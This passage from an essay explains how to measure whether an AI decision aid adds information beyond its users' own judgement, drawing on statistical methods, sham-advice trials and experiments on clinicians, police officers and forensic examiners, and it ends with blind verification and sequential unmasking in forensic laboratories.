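Researchers were slow to apply the idea. A 1984 review found only 32 suitable studies, and many common tests had never been studied this way. Some results showed no benefit from extra information. For example, judges who saw videotapes of interviews as well as transcripts did no better than judges with the transcripts alone. Hunsley and Meyer also stress that an increment found in one setting may not carry over to another where the condition is much rarer or more common, so a hospital can't simply adopt a figure from elsewhere.

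### Measuring the gain in payoff

Guo and colleagues generalise this from prediction to decisions. Let R(V) be the highest average payoff that an ideal decision-maker could earn by knowing V, where V might be a set of outputs or judgements. If D stands for the users' recorded decisions and V for the aid's outputs, the aid's agent-complementary information value is

ACIV(V; D) = R(D ∪ V) − R(D).

Their algorithm fits the two formulas already described and, for each case, picks the action with the best expected payoff under each formula's prediction. It then calculates the difference between what the two actions would have earned given the true outcome, and averages this over all cases. They advise fitting and scoring on separate cases and checking that the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. They prove that if payoffs run from 0 to 1, poor calibration can make the estimate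 too low by at most twice the average calibration error. In the worst case, an average error of 0.03 would make the estimate 0.06 too low, which is more than B's entire contribution.

The researchers applied the framework to an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Each person gave a probability, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their answer, so the data include judgements made before the advice. The researchers measured value by the Brier score, on a scale where 0% represents a fixed guess and 100% represents the best use of everything recorded, including seven hand-labelled features of the videos.

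| Source | Share of the available value |
|---|---|
| People alone | About 15% |
| People after seeing the model's prediction | About 30% |
| The model's predictions | About 65% |

The 15% and 65% figures each measure one source on its own, so the difference between them is only the minimum the model adds. People's first answers and the model's predictions together must be worth at least 65%, since an ideal decision-maker could ignore people's answers, and at most 100%. The model therefore adds between 50 and 85 points to people's unaided judgement. Their final answers captured less than half of the value of the model's predictions alone, but that reflects how people used the predictions.

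A second experiment resembles the choice between aids A and B. Guo and colleagues built two models that estimated house prices with almost the same average error, 14.3% and 14.5%. The first used two features of each house that the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. The second used only features that participants understood. Used ideally, the first model would have cut the error by 4.6 percentage points beyond what participants' own estimates allowed, and the second by 2.0 points. A buyer comparing only accuracy would have had almost no reason to prefer either model.

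### Why a more accurate aid can add less

Amin and colleagues define nearly the same quantity as the marginal value of an AI system's information A to a human with information H:

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

Here v is how much the information could reduce expected loss if someone used it perfectly. The main difference from the other formula is that H covers everything the user knows, while D covers only what she wrote down.

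In their model, knowledge is a collection of separate clues. Suppose a user estimates a quantity from ten equally good, independent measurements, and everyone also starts with background knowledge worth one more measurement. The expected squared error with k measurements is 1/(1 + k), in suitable units, so the user's is 1/11, or about 0.091. A hospital can buy her one of two aids.

| | Measurements the aid uses | Of these, already known to the user | Error of the aid alone | Error of user and aid together |
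|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad aid | 12 | 10 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Narrow aid | 4 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The broad aid is more accurate than the user and far more accurate than the narrow one. But it gives her only two new measurements, while the narrow aid gives her four.

Improving an aid can still be worthwhile. Amin and colleagues prove that if the share of the aid's information that the user already has stays the same, a more accurate aid always adds more for an ideal user. They also argue that this share tends to stay stable when a system improves but keeps drawing on the same kinds of sources. The risk that a more accurate aid adds less is greater when a buyer compares different products, or when a new version gains access to the user's own notes.

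An aid can also be worth more when combined with its user's judgement than on its own. In the rare-disease example, it takes two positive flags to raise the chance of disease above 50%. If physicians treat only patients above that level, the AI system's flag is worth nothing by itself, but it leads to treatment when the physician has also flagged the patient.

All of this requires outcomes, which may take years to arrive. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied what a user can safely do in the meantime. If h is her estimate and a is the aid's, and both average zero, she can remove the part of a that h predicts:

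r = a − [Cov(h, a)/Var(h)] × h.

The remainder r is uncorrelated with her own estimate, but without outcomes she can't tell whether it is information or noise. They prove, for normally distributed errors, that giving r a small weight is certain to help on average if the aid tracks the truth to some known minimum degree and its errors aren't positively correlated with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee survives only when

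error covariance < (minimum covariance of aid and truth) × (share of the variation in her estimates that is error).

The right-hand side gets smaller as the user gets better, so an expert can tolerate less shared error than a novice. Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of language models and found that the errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed weakened the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. The models may still have added information, but users couldn't count on a gain before checking the forecasts against outcomes.

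### Fixing the payoff first

An aid can improve the Brier score through any useful change in the user's probability, but a user who has to act gains only if her action changes. Suppose she acts whenever the chance that a case is positive is above 50%. When she thinks a case is positive and B disagrees, the chance falls from 80% to 54%, and she still acts. When she thinks it is negative and B disagrees, the chance rises from 20% to 46%, and she still doesn't act. B never changes her decision, so she gains nothing from it. If she acts only above 60%, B's disagreement stops her from acting on cases she thinks are positive, because 54% is below her threshold.

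The right threshold depends on how harmful the two possible mistakes are. If acting needlessly is 1.5 times as harmful as missing a positive case, the threshold is 1.5/(1.5 + 1), or 60%. The table shows the total harm from mistakes in 1,000 cases, counting each missed positive case as 1.

| Cost of acting needlessly | Threshold | User alone | User with B | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 200 | 200 | 0 |
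| 1.5 | 60% | 250 | 226.5 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 500 | 284 | 216 |
| 9 | 90% | 500 | 399 | 101 |
| 19 | 95% | 500 | 500 | 0 |

In the 60% row, B's disagreement stops the user from acting in 169 cases. Acting would have been needless in 77 of them and right in the other 92, so the saving is 77 × 1.5 − 92, or 23.5. B is most valuable at 80%, where the user's own judgement leaves her exactly undecided. At 95%, even B's agreement can't make her sure enough to act. Aid A would save nothing in any row.

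An evaluator who chose the threshold after seeing these results could report a saving of anything from 0 to 216. She should therefore decide beforehand how to weigh the two mistakes, together with the people they will affect. If they can't agree, or if the weights should differ between users, she can report the result at every threshold. Guo and colleagues did this with five models that read chest X-rays and found that one was the most informative at every threshold, so it is the best choice of the five however the two mistakes are weighed. Clinical statisticians use a similar method called decision curve analysis, which plots a model's net benefit against the threshold.

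Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, show how much the threshold can matter with real experts. They asked the reverse question, how much a radiologist adds to a model that reads chest X-rays, for five radiologists and five conditions. On average, the radiologists' readings substantially improved the model's predictions. With a threshold of 1/2, readings that improved the prediction more also tended to be worth more to the decision, for all 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. With a threshold of 5/6, the readings never changed the best action in 18 of the 25. Even among the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, about 97% of readings had no estimated value for the decision.

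The radiologists' readings were equally informative in both calculations. Each radiologist was scored against the majority vote of the other four, so shared habits may make the readings look more informative than they were. But that weakness applies equally at both thresholds, so it can't explain the difference in results.

The difference also matters when each consultation costs money. Shah and colleagues simulated sending only a tenth of the X-rays to a radiologist, with a threshold of 1/2 and one point for each correct decision. Choosing the cases where a reading was most likely to improve the decision raised the average score by 0.088 points per case, compared with 0.046 for choosing those where it would be most informative and 0.039 for choosing at random. A hospital that pays for each use of an aid could ration it in the same way.

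### Testing whether the aid adds anything at all

A conditional-independence test, such as the swapping test of Alur and colleagues, checks only whether the judgements under test add anything. It doesn't need a payoff or a fitted formula, and it produces a p-value, the chance of seeing a pattern at least as strong as the one observed if the judgements added nothing. Evaluators should interpret the p-value carefully because it can change with the number of pairs tested, as it did in the study's data on emergency-room doctors. With the 100 best-matched pairs from 3,617 patients, the p-value was 0.061, which is conventionally considered "not significant". With 250 pairs from the same records it was 0.003, and with 500 it was below 0.001.

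A tiny p-value doesn't mean the added information is large. In the test with 1,000 pairs, swapping the two decisions would have made the doctors' record worse in 42 pairs, better in two and no different in the rest. Random swapping would get about 22 of those 44 pairs right, and the doctors got 42. Their extra information therefore let them get about 20 more pairs right, or 40 patients out of 2,000, which is two percentage points of accuracy.

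Alur and colleagues suggest complementing their test with a comparison of predictions made with and without the expert, and an evaluator of an aid should likewise report both the test result and the comparison. They also warn that the test does not account for any effect a prediction has on the outcome. If a nurse acts on an alarm and saves the patient, the records may show the alarm as false, which is another reason to run the aid silently.

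### Records that leave out what the user knew

The most dangerous error is crediting the aid with information that came from the user. An aid might only reproduce the answer and confidence of the user described earlier, who is right 95% of the time when sure and 65% when hesitant. If the evaluator recorded her view as a yes or no, the baseline Brier score is 0.160, and adding the aid's output lowers it to 0.1375. This improvement of 0.0225 is two thirds of what B achieves, but it comes entirely from the user's own confidence, which the evaluator didn't record.

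Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how easily this happens. Ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths are correlated because both rise on hot days, and the correlation disappears once a researcher allows for temperature. But when the researcher had only people's rough ratings of how hot it felt, in simulations with 120 days of data, ice-cream sales still seemed to help predict deaths 92% of the time. The ratings captured only part of the effect of temperature, and some of the rest was wrongly attributed to ice-cream sales. In an evaluation of an aid, the user's real belief corresponds to temperature, and whatever she wrote down corresponds to the ratings.

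More data makes this worse, because a test on a large sample can detect even a small leftover effect. In one of their scenarios, with 30,000 observations and measurements that most psychologists would consider reliable, a useless predictor passed the test 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With less reliable measurements, the rate was 76%.

The chest X-ray study by Guo and colleagues may have this problem. They reduced each radiologist's written report to positive, negative or uncertain, and found that every model offered at least 20% of the total available value beyond those labels. But a report can also describe how severe a finding is or how doubtful the radiologist felt, so some of what the models seemed to add may already have been in the reports.

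Asking for a probability between 0% and 100% removes most of the coarseness, though people's numbers are still noisy. Evaluators can measure the noise by having some users judge the same cases twice without the aid, some weeks apart, and treating the second answer as an aid's output. If the second answer improves on the first, the first was an incomplete record of what the users thought. An aid should produce a larger improvement than this before anyone credits it with new information.

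### Reporting an upper bound

Small samples cause the opposite error, in which a useful aid seems to add nothing. With 50 cases, an evaluator would fail to find a statistically significant improvement from aid B about two times in three, even though B lowers the Brier score by a fifth. She would need about 180 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For an aid that is right 65% of the time, with errors independent of the user's, she would need about 560 cases to have the same chance. These figures exclude the noise from fitting the formulas, so the real requirements are somewhat higher.

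An evaluator who finds no significant improvement should therefore report the largest improvement the data still allow, rather than conclude that the aid adds nothing. Suppose she tests aid A on 1,000 cases. It disagrees with the user in 50 of them, and the user is right in 40 of those. A 95% confidence interval for the user's chance of being right when A disagrees runs from 66% to 90%. Every value in that range is within 14 points of 80%, the user's chance of being right when A agrees. By the earlier formula, the improvement in the Brier score is then at most about 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.14², or 0.0009. B's improvement was more than 35 times this limit.

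With only 100 cases, she would expect five disagreements, with the user right in four. The interval would then run from 28% to 99%, and the improvement could be as large as 0.013. Neither test would show a significant effect, but only the larger one would give good grounds for rejecting the aid.

This formula does not apply when the judgements and outputs are probabilities. The evaluator can instead draw many random samples from her data, with replacement, and repeat the calculation on each. The range of the middle 95% of the results is an approximate confidence interval. The interval will be too narrow if she draws single cases instead of keeping all the cases from each sampled user or patient together.

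*AIA Forecaster* shows why a claim that a source adds nothing needs an upper bound on how much it could add. On a second set of only 76 questions, the system was more accurate than the market, and the best mixture of the two forecasts gave the market a weight of 0.14. The report concludes that the market price added nothing to the system's forecasts. But the 95% interval for that weight ran from 0 to 0.58, so the data were also compatible with a mixture that relied mostly on the market.

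An upper bound is most useful when the evaluator has decided beforehand what size of improvement would be too small to matter. She can define this in terms of the Brier score or the decision itself. If the user acts when the probability is above 60%, testing aid A on 1,000 cases is enough, because even the lowest plausible figure, 66%, would leave the user's decision unchanged. After 100 cases, the figure could still be as low as 28%, so the evaluator would have to keep testing.

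## Comparing decisions made with the aid, without it and with sham advice

An aid can pass all the tests described so far without changing any decisions, because those tests measure what an ideal user could learn from its output. Suppose a user is right 80% of the time, an aid is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 26% of cases, and the aid is right in 69% of those disagreements. If the user accepts the aid's answer only when it matches her own, she will still be right 80% of the time and will have gained only confidence.

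### Accepting only the advice that agrees

In several experiments, professionals have tended to favour advice that confirmed what they already believed. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental-health professionals and psychology students advice from a mock AI system about how to assess and prioritise patients. Participants were more inclined to trust and accept advice that matched their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that didn't match it.

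In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers on 294 short scenarios in which suspects were fleeing a crime. A mock AI system recommended one of two places for the officer to go. One place fitted what officers had said in interviews, such as that cash-machine robbers usually escape by motorway. The researchers randomly assigned which place the system recommended. On a scale from 1 to 7, officers' trust in the recommendation averaged about 5.25 when it fitted and 4.87 when it didn't (p = 0.003). Explaining the recommendation made no significant difference. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice, so the gap in trust would correspond to only about 10% higher odds.

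Neither experiment proves that anyone was biased. In the opening example, the aid is right in 97% of the cases where it agrees with the user and 69% of those where it disagrees, so she should trust it more when it agrees. Her mistake is to reject its advice when it disagrees, even though it is usually right in those cases too. If it were right in only 46% of its disagreements, like aid B earlier, she would do better to keep her own answer, provided both kinds of mistake were equally harmful. An evaluator therefore needs to know the correct answers to tell whether selective acceptance does any harm.

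Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real model's estimate on the screen. They treated each final answer as a weighted mixture of the expert's first estimate and the model's, and looked at cases where the expert's estimate was more than five percentage points off both times.

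| | Weight on the expert's first estimate | Weight on the model's estimate | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model within 15 points of the expert, and wrong in the same direction | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| Model further away | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

The experts seem to have relied more on the model when it repeated their own mistake, but the selection of cases probably exaggerates the difference. When the model was accurate and far from an expert's first estimate, experts who followed it ended up right and were dropped from the table, leaving mostly those who hadn't. This couldn't happen in the top row, where the model was wrong too. The experiment also had no group that judged the images twice without advice, so the weights include ordinary changes of mind over two weeks. The gap in confidence could partly reflect images that looked easier to both the expert and the model.

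*AI and XAI second opinion* uses the term "false confirmation" for when an AI system agrees with a doctor's wrong decision. The article describes a dispute between ethicists over how to respond. Kempt and Nagel would accept the AI system's opinion as the second opinion unless it differs sharply from the first doctor's, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion even when the system agrees. Kempt and Nagel's rule is dangerous if false confirmation is common, because it brings in another person only when the system and the doctor sharply disagree.

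Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenbacke on predicting repeated ear infections, in which almost no doctor revised a wrong decision after the AI system confirmed it. These confirmed mistakes made up two thirds of all the errors. But the doctors had made them before seeing the advice, and some would have kept them anyway. To measure how many errors persisted because of the confirmation, the experiment would also need doctors who reconsidered the same cases without the AI advice.

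### Following advice that is wrong

Users also make the opposite mistake of following wrong advice. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. In one experiment, an aid labelled each pair "same" or "different", and participants knew that it was right 97.6% of the time. On pairs of different people that the aid wrongly labelled "same", accuracy fell by 14.8 points from its earlier unaided level. In a group without the aid, accuracy on those pairs fell by 2.6 points. These figures are rough because they come from only two pairs of photographs.

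The same participants often overruled the aid when it was right, so they did worse with it than the aid did alone. In a later experiment, participants often failed to correct the aid's errors, even though those errors were on pairs that more than 89% of people judged correctly without help.

How closely users follow an aid can depend on the conditions in which they use it. In the pathology experiment, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. On average across all their answers, experts moved 55% of the way towards the model's estimate with the countdown and 49% without it (p = 0.005). A test in a quiet room may therefore underestimate how closely the same people would follow the aid on a busy ward.

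### A trial with three groups

A randomised trial can measure the combined effect of these habits. The evaluator randomly assigns cases or users to no advice, the real aid or sham advice, which looks like the aid's output but carries no information about the case. Each user records an answer and her confidence in it, sees any advice assigned, and answers again. Users don't know whether their advice is real.

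| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Real aid against no advice | The whole effect of introducing the aid |
| Sham advice against no advice | The effect of receiving something that looks like advice, including reassurance |
| Real aid against sham advice | The effect of the information in the output, as users actually use it |

Users in the no-advice group should also look at each case again before giving their second answer. Otherwise the evaluator will credit the aid with improvements that came from reconsidering the case. Writing down a first answer may make people more attached to it, so she could add a small group that sees the real aid without answering first.

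The simplest sham advice is the aid's output from another case, chosen at random. It looks like real advice but agrees with the user too rarely. The aid in the opening example agrees with its user in 74% of cases, whereas a random output would agree in only 50% if positive and negative cases are equally common. Because agreement reassures people, the real and sham groups would differ in reassurance as well as information.

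A better sham waits for the user's first answer, then shows the real aid's output from an earlier case in which a user gave the same answer. When users give probabilities, the evaluator can match cases with similar probabilities. This sham agrees with users as often as the real aid does, but it adds no information about the truth beyond their own answer. If the real aid also adds none, the two groups should get the same results, apart from chance.

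### An experiment with nearly random advice

Carragher and Hancock came close to such a trial by giving some people an aid that was right only 54.8% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. They ran the experiment twice. Participants knew their aid's accuracy the first time, but the second time the researchers told everyone only that it was right on "most" trials.

| Aid | Accuracy before and after, aid's accuracy known | Accuracy before and after, aid's accuracy unknown |
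|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% → 75.1% | 77.8% → 76.6% |
| Right 54.8% of the time | 73.9% → 73.6% | 76.0% → 75.0% |
| Right 92.9% of the time | 76.6% → 84.0% | 74.3% → 81.2% |

The last column is the better comparison because both groups with an aid had read the same description of it. The accurate aid improved people's results by about 7.9 points more than the nearly random one, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5 to 11.3. People with the nearly random aid did about as well as people with no aid, although the interval for that difference runs from about −2.7 to +3.3 points. The benefit of the accurate aid seems to have come from its information rather than from merely receiving advice.

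People may still have followed some of the nearly random labels. If they did so only on pairs where they would otherwise have guessed, their accuracy would hardly have changed. Carragher and Hancock describe an earlier experiment by Howard and colleagues in which a fictitious system was right on half of its 12 pairs. People's ratings of how similar the faces looked moved towards the system's labels, whether the labels were right or wrong. An evaluator who looks only at average accuracy can miss this influence.

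### Reading the changed decisions

A table of changed decisions shows more than final accuracy does. The figures below come from an invented trial with 1,000 cases in each group. In every group, users' first answers were right in 800 cases, and their average confidence in those answers was 80%. The informative aid is the one from the opening example, and the echoing aid is aid A from earlier, which repeats the user's answer in 95% of cases. Users changed their answer in half of the cases where the advice disagreed with them.

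| | No advice | Echoing aid | Informative aid | Sham version of the informative aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, unchanged | 790 | 780 | 760 | 696 |
| Right to wrong | 10 | 20 | 40 | 104 |
| Wrong to right | 10 | 5 | 90 | 26 |
| Wrong, unchanged | 190 | 195 | 110 | 174 |
| Right at the end | 800 | 785 | 850 | 722 |
| Share of unchanged answers that were right | 81% | 80% | 87% | 80% |
| Final confidence in unchanged answers | 81% | 92% | 88% | 88% |

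The informative aid corrected 90 mistakes and caused 40, for a net gain of 50 right answers. The sham led users to change their minds just as often, 130 times, but four out of five changes were for the worse, for a net loss of 78. Compared with the sham, the information in the real aid's output therefore added 128 right answers. The gain over no advice was smaller because users couldn't tell good objections from bad ones and followed half of each.

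With the echoing aid, 975 answers stayed the same and confidence in them rose to 92%, but only 80% of them were right. Unchanged decisions with higher confidence indicate ratification if accuracy does not rise too. Confidence in unchanged answers also rose with the informative aid, to 88%, but this was justified because 87% of them were right. With the sham advice, confidence was also 88% but only 80% of the unchanged answers were right, so the eight-point gap reflected reassurance alone.

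Recording first answers also makes the trial more precise. The informative aid produced 50 more right answers than no advice. The margin of error on that difference is about 33 if the evaluator compares only the final answers, but about 24 if she compares how many answers improved or worsened in each group, because this cancels out much of the variation in case difficulty. Both figures assume that cases are independent.

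Results from the same user often aren't independent, because her habits affect all her cases. If a trial randomises users, each user judges 40 cases, and the correlation between results from the same user is 0.05, the trial needs 1 + 39 × 0.05, or about three, times as many cases as it would if the results were independent. Randomising cases instead avoids most of this increase, but each user then sees both real and sham advice, and may stop trusting the real advice after a few obviously bad sham outputs.

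### When some outcomes stay hidden

A trial can also help when, as with parole, users can observe outcomes only for the people they release. A court can't count the defendants it detained needlessly. But if the trial randomly assigns which cases come with the aid's advice, both groups should contain about the same number of defendants who would not reoffend if released. If judges release more of these defendants in one group than in the other, they needlessly detain about that many fewer in that group.

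Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Judges release 700 without the aid, of whom 100 reoffend and 600 don't. They release 730 with it, of whom 110 reoffend and 620 don't. The aid therefore led to 10 more releases of people who reoffended and 20 fewer needless detentions, although the total number of needless detentions remains unknown. Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues use this kind of reasoning in a framework for judging whether AI recommendations improve human decisions, and they have applied the framework to court data. The calculation assumes that the advice affects reoffending only through the judge's decision. The court must also decide how many needless detentions are as bad as one release of a person who reoffends.

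### Whether extra information reaches the decision

Guo and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions with an aid that has more information to add, using the two equally accurate house-price models described earlier. They recruited 421 people, who each priced 12 houses alone and then revised the prices after seeing a model's estimate. For an ideal user, the first model would have cut the average error by 2.6 percentage points more than the second. In practice, the first model cut the error by 6.24 points and the second cut it by 5.96, a difference of 0.28. The 95% intervals for the two figures overlap.

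The result depended on how the researchers explained the estimates. Some people saw only the estimate, some also saw how many dollars each feature had added or subtracted, and a third group saw those amounts with highlights on the features where the model had information that people's guesses tended to lack. In the third group, the first model cut the error by 6.94 points and the second by 5.31, and the intervals around these two figures don't overlap.

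If the groups were about equal in size, the averages imply that the second model did slightly better in the other two groups, at about 6.3 points against 5.9. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that extra information improves decisions by itself, but better evidence that people use it when something points them to it.

The second model cut the error by nearly six points, although it could improve on an ideal use of people's first guesses by only two. Much of its benefit may have come from correcting how people used features they could already see. Some may have come from second thoughts, since no comparison group revised its guesses without advice. An aid that adds little information can thus still improve decisions by correcting its users' systematic errors. The earlier calculations don't count this benefit because they remove those errors before measuring what the aid adds.

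### Advice that replaces further checks

Participants in these experiments judged a fixed set of photographs or facts. At work, users can usually order another test or read more of the file, and advice may affect whether they do. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a rational user who sees free advice, decides how much more evidence to buy, and then acts. The user weighs the value of a better decision against the cost of the evidence, but Chen, Lin and Huang judge the aid only by the quality of her final decision.

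In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients of three kinds. Leaving a patient untreated is always worth 0.

| Kind of patient | Share | Value of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | 1 |
| Unsuitable for treatment | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Without advice, she gathers some evidence about everyone. Her decisions are then worth 0.364 per patient on average, but gathering the evidence takes away 0.244, which leaves her 0.120. Suppose an aid now identifies every severe case perfectly. She treats those patients, which is worth 0.10 × 3, or 0.300. The remaining patients are twice as likely to be unsuitable as low-risk, and more evidence about them no longer seems worth gathering. She therefore stops checking and treats none of them, including the low-risk patients who would have benefited. The value of her decisions falls by 18%, from 0.364 to 0.300, although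 the advice was never wrong. She is better off herself, because she no longer gathers evidence and is left with 0.300 instead of 0.120.

Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states, such as ill or healthy. But their proof assumes that the cost of evidence depends on how much uncertainty it removes, and that the user can buy as much or as little as she likes. Many real tests have a fixed price, and then it can happen even with two states. Suppose half of patients are ill, a right decision is worth 1, and a perfect test costs 0.3. Without advice, the doctor tests everyone, because testing gives her 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 per patient and guessing would give her 0.5. With an aid that is right 75% of the time, the test would add only 0.25, which is less than it costs, so she skips it and follows the aid. Her accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

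Improving the aid may not solve the problem straight away. Chen and colleagues also show that whenever harmful advice of this kind exists, there is a way of making advice steadily more informative that first worsens decisions and then improves them. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real users behave like this. They recommend recording follow-up tests, searches and reviews of records as well as final decisions. In a trial with a sham group, the evaluator can also see whether users check less after sham advice, which would show that reassurance alone is enough to reduce their checking.

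### Where sham advice is unacceptable

The sham advice in the invented trial led to 78 fewer right answers per 1,000 cases, which no hospital could accept with live patients. An evaluator can usually run the sham group on closed cases instead, with users who have agreed to receive some worthless advice. She should tell them afterwards which outputs were shams, in case they learned something wrong from one. The exercise uses staff time, and people may take closed cases less seriously than live ones.

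For live cases, the evaluator can instead run the aid without showing users its output, as in some of the sepsis studies. This is fairly cheap, but it can't show how users would respond. It is more useful inside a trial, where the evaluator can do this for the no-advice group and find the cases in which the aid would have disagreed with the user. In the invented trial, the informative aid disagreed in 260 cases per 1,000. Nearly all of its effect on accuracy should appear in those cases, while any rise in confidence or drop in checking should be clearest in the other 740, where the aid agreed with the user. Before starting, the hospital needs a rule for what to do if a hidden output suggests that a patient is in immediate danger.

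A hospital that has already decided to buy an aid can introduce it to wards in a random order. Every ward eventually gets the aid, and the evaluator should compare wards that have it with wards still waiting in the same period. If better training is raising accuracy by two points a quarter, comparing the two quarters before the aid arrived with the two after would show a four-point gain even if the aid did nothing. Staggered introduction needs many wards, since staff on one ward share habits, and it can't show whether the aid adds information or only reassures staff. A small trial of sham advice on closed cases can test that.

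The evaluator should count every case assigned to the aid, including those where nobody read the output. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. An aid that adds 50 right decisions per 1,000 cases when people read it would add only 6.5 if they read it 13% of the time. A trial would need about 59 times as many cases to detect the smaller effect, so it is worth checking whether people read the output before paying for a trial.

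## Keeping the user's belief out of daily work

An aid that passes every test before an organisation buys it can still later repeat its users' beliefs, because staff keep finding new ways to tell it, or each other, what they expect. Forensic laboratories have written procedures to prevent this, and most of those procedures also apply to AI aids.

### Blind verification

In many laboratories, a second examiner checks a match before anyone reports it. In open verification, she knows what the first examiner concluded. In blind verification, she receives the same items without that conclusion and records her own before anyone compares the two.

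It is hard to keep a first conclusion from the person checking it. *Report of Findings* (Nichols, 2024) reviews an error at Rhode Island's state crime laboratory, where three examiners wrongly matched 13 cartridge cases to a Glock pistol. One examiner made the match in 2021 and a second verified it. In 2024 the first examiner could not testify, so the second re-examined the case and a third verified his work. Some of the marks were different enough to rule the pistol out at once, but all three examiners missed this. The laboratory had a policy of blind verification, but its worksheet appears to have shown both examiners' results, and the third examiner said that the first had innocently mentioned the match in conversation.

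The match probably also discouraged people from looking further. In April 2022 a national database linked the cartridge cases to a different Glock. Nichols finds it understandable that an investigator would not pursue this lead, since the laboratory had already confirmed which gun had fired them.

In Scientific American's *Firearm Forensics Is Still Troubled by Systemic Failure*, the psychologist Nicholas Scurich mentions a firearms examiner who testified that in over 50 years he had never seen a second examiner disagree with the first. Examiners who worked separately would sometimes disagree, if only about which comparisons were inconclusive.

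The experiment by Langenburg and colleagues shows how knowing another examiner's conclusion affects verifiers. All the fingerprint experts judged the same six pairs of prints. Sixteen also received a worksheet and an official report with the supposed opinions of a famous expert, 12 received a worksheet from an ordinary trained examiner, and 15 received only the prints. Seeing another examiner's opinions mainly made experts more reluctant to declare a match. Experts who saw those opinions made 4 errors, while medical students made 46. There were twice as many students, so they made about six times as many errors per person.

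Such caution protects innocent suspects, but a verifier who answers "inconclusive" doesn't confirm a correct match or correct a wrong one. The Rhode Island examiners made the opposite mistake. Experts in an experiment may be more suspicious of a colleague's conclusion than they are at work, where the colleague is usually right.

Nobody has yet shown how many errors blind verification prevents. OSAC (2025), the American forensic standards body, reports in a research request that no complete, well-designed study comparing blind with open verification of fingerprints has been published. OSAC's *Standards Library* nevertheless lists a best-practice recommendation for verifying fingerprints, and OSAC has added a standard for verifying toolmarks to its registry. In the research request, OSAC suggests that better evidence might justify stricter requirements.

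### Reading the evidence before seeing the suspect's sample

DNA from a crime scene may be a mixture from several people, with parts missing. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may interpret the gaps to fit it. *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed preventing this by controlling the order in which the analyst sees information.

The DNA analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample alone. She records which genetic variants it contains, how many people contributed to it, how likely the test is to have missed something, and which variants would include or exclude a person. Then she sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and updates her record. Next she calculates what share of people would fit what remains. She sees the suspect's profile last, when it is too late to adjust the calculation to suit him. A case manager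 who knows the whole case decides what to test and keeps irrelevant details from her.

*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) proposed a version for forensic work in general, called linear sequential unmasking. A strict order would stop an examiner from using a real detail that she noticed only during the comparison. *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* (Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, 2013) describes a compromise for fingerprints, in which the examiner may change her first analysis but must log and justify the change. Dror has suggested letting her change only features she had marked as ambiguous rather than clear.

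The same report tested whether the order matters. The researchers added test prints to the work of 24 examiners, who thought they were doing ordinary casework. Sometimes an examiner saw a crime-scene print alone and said whether it was good enough to identify someone. At other times, she compared it with a second print, and the researchers counted either a match or a non-match as a judgment that the crime-scene print was usable.

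| Quality of the crime-scene print | Usable when seen alone | Usable beside a matching print | Usable beside a non-matching print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly good | 97.0% | 91.1% | 95.6% |
| Borderline | 32.5% | 21.0% | 57.3% |
| Clearly bad | 2.4% | 5.4% | 12.9% |

Seeing the second print clearly affected what examiners did with the first, especially in borderline cases, but the figures don't show that it made them less accurate. A smudge too poor to identify anyone may still be good enough to rule someone out, which could explain much of the last column. The quality grades can't show whether accuracy fell either, because they came from four other examiners who had also seen each print alone.

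The clearest sign of harm is in a small group of cases where examiners saw a clearly bad print beside a print from the same finger. Of the 18 firm conclusions they reached in these cases, one was right and the other 17 excluded the true source.

In a second experiment, examiners read that a colleague had found the print "suitable" or "unsuitable". For prints that most graders had considered usable, examiners rejected 23.0% with the "unsuitable" label and 16.5% with the "suitable" one. The labels made no detectable difference to how often examiners accepted a print. Like Langenburg's experts, the examiners were influenced mainly towards caution.

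The biologist Jeffrey Wells replied to Krane and colleagues' proposal that nobody knew how common such bias was in DNA work. He said that if laboratories adopted the procedure, nobody would know whether it had done any good. Krane and colleagues agreed that research was needed but thought it foolish to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune. Another critic, Brent Ostrum, checked the studies they cited and found that several had tested only students.

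The procedure takes little effort, so this evidence is probably enough to justify it. A laboratory can also partly answer Wells by counting how often examiners change their analysis after seeing the suspect's sample, and checking whether the changes bring the analysis closer to that sample. In cases with known answers, the laboratory can check whether the changes were improvements.

### Planting cases in ordinary work

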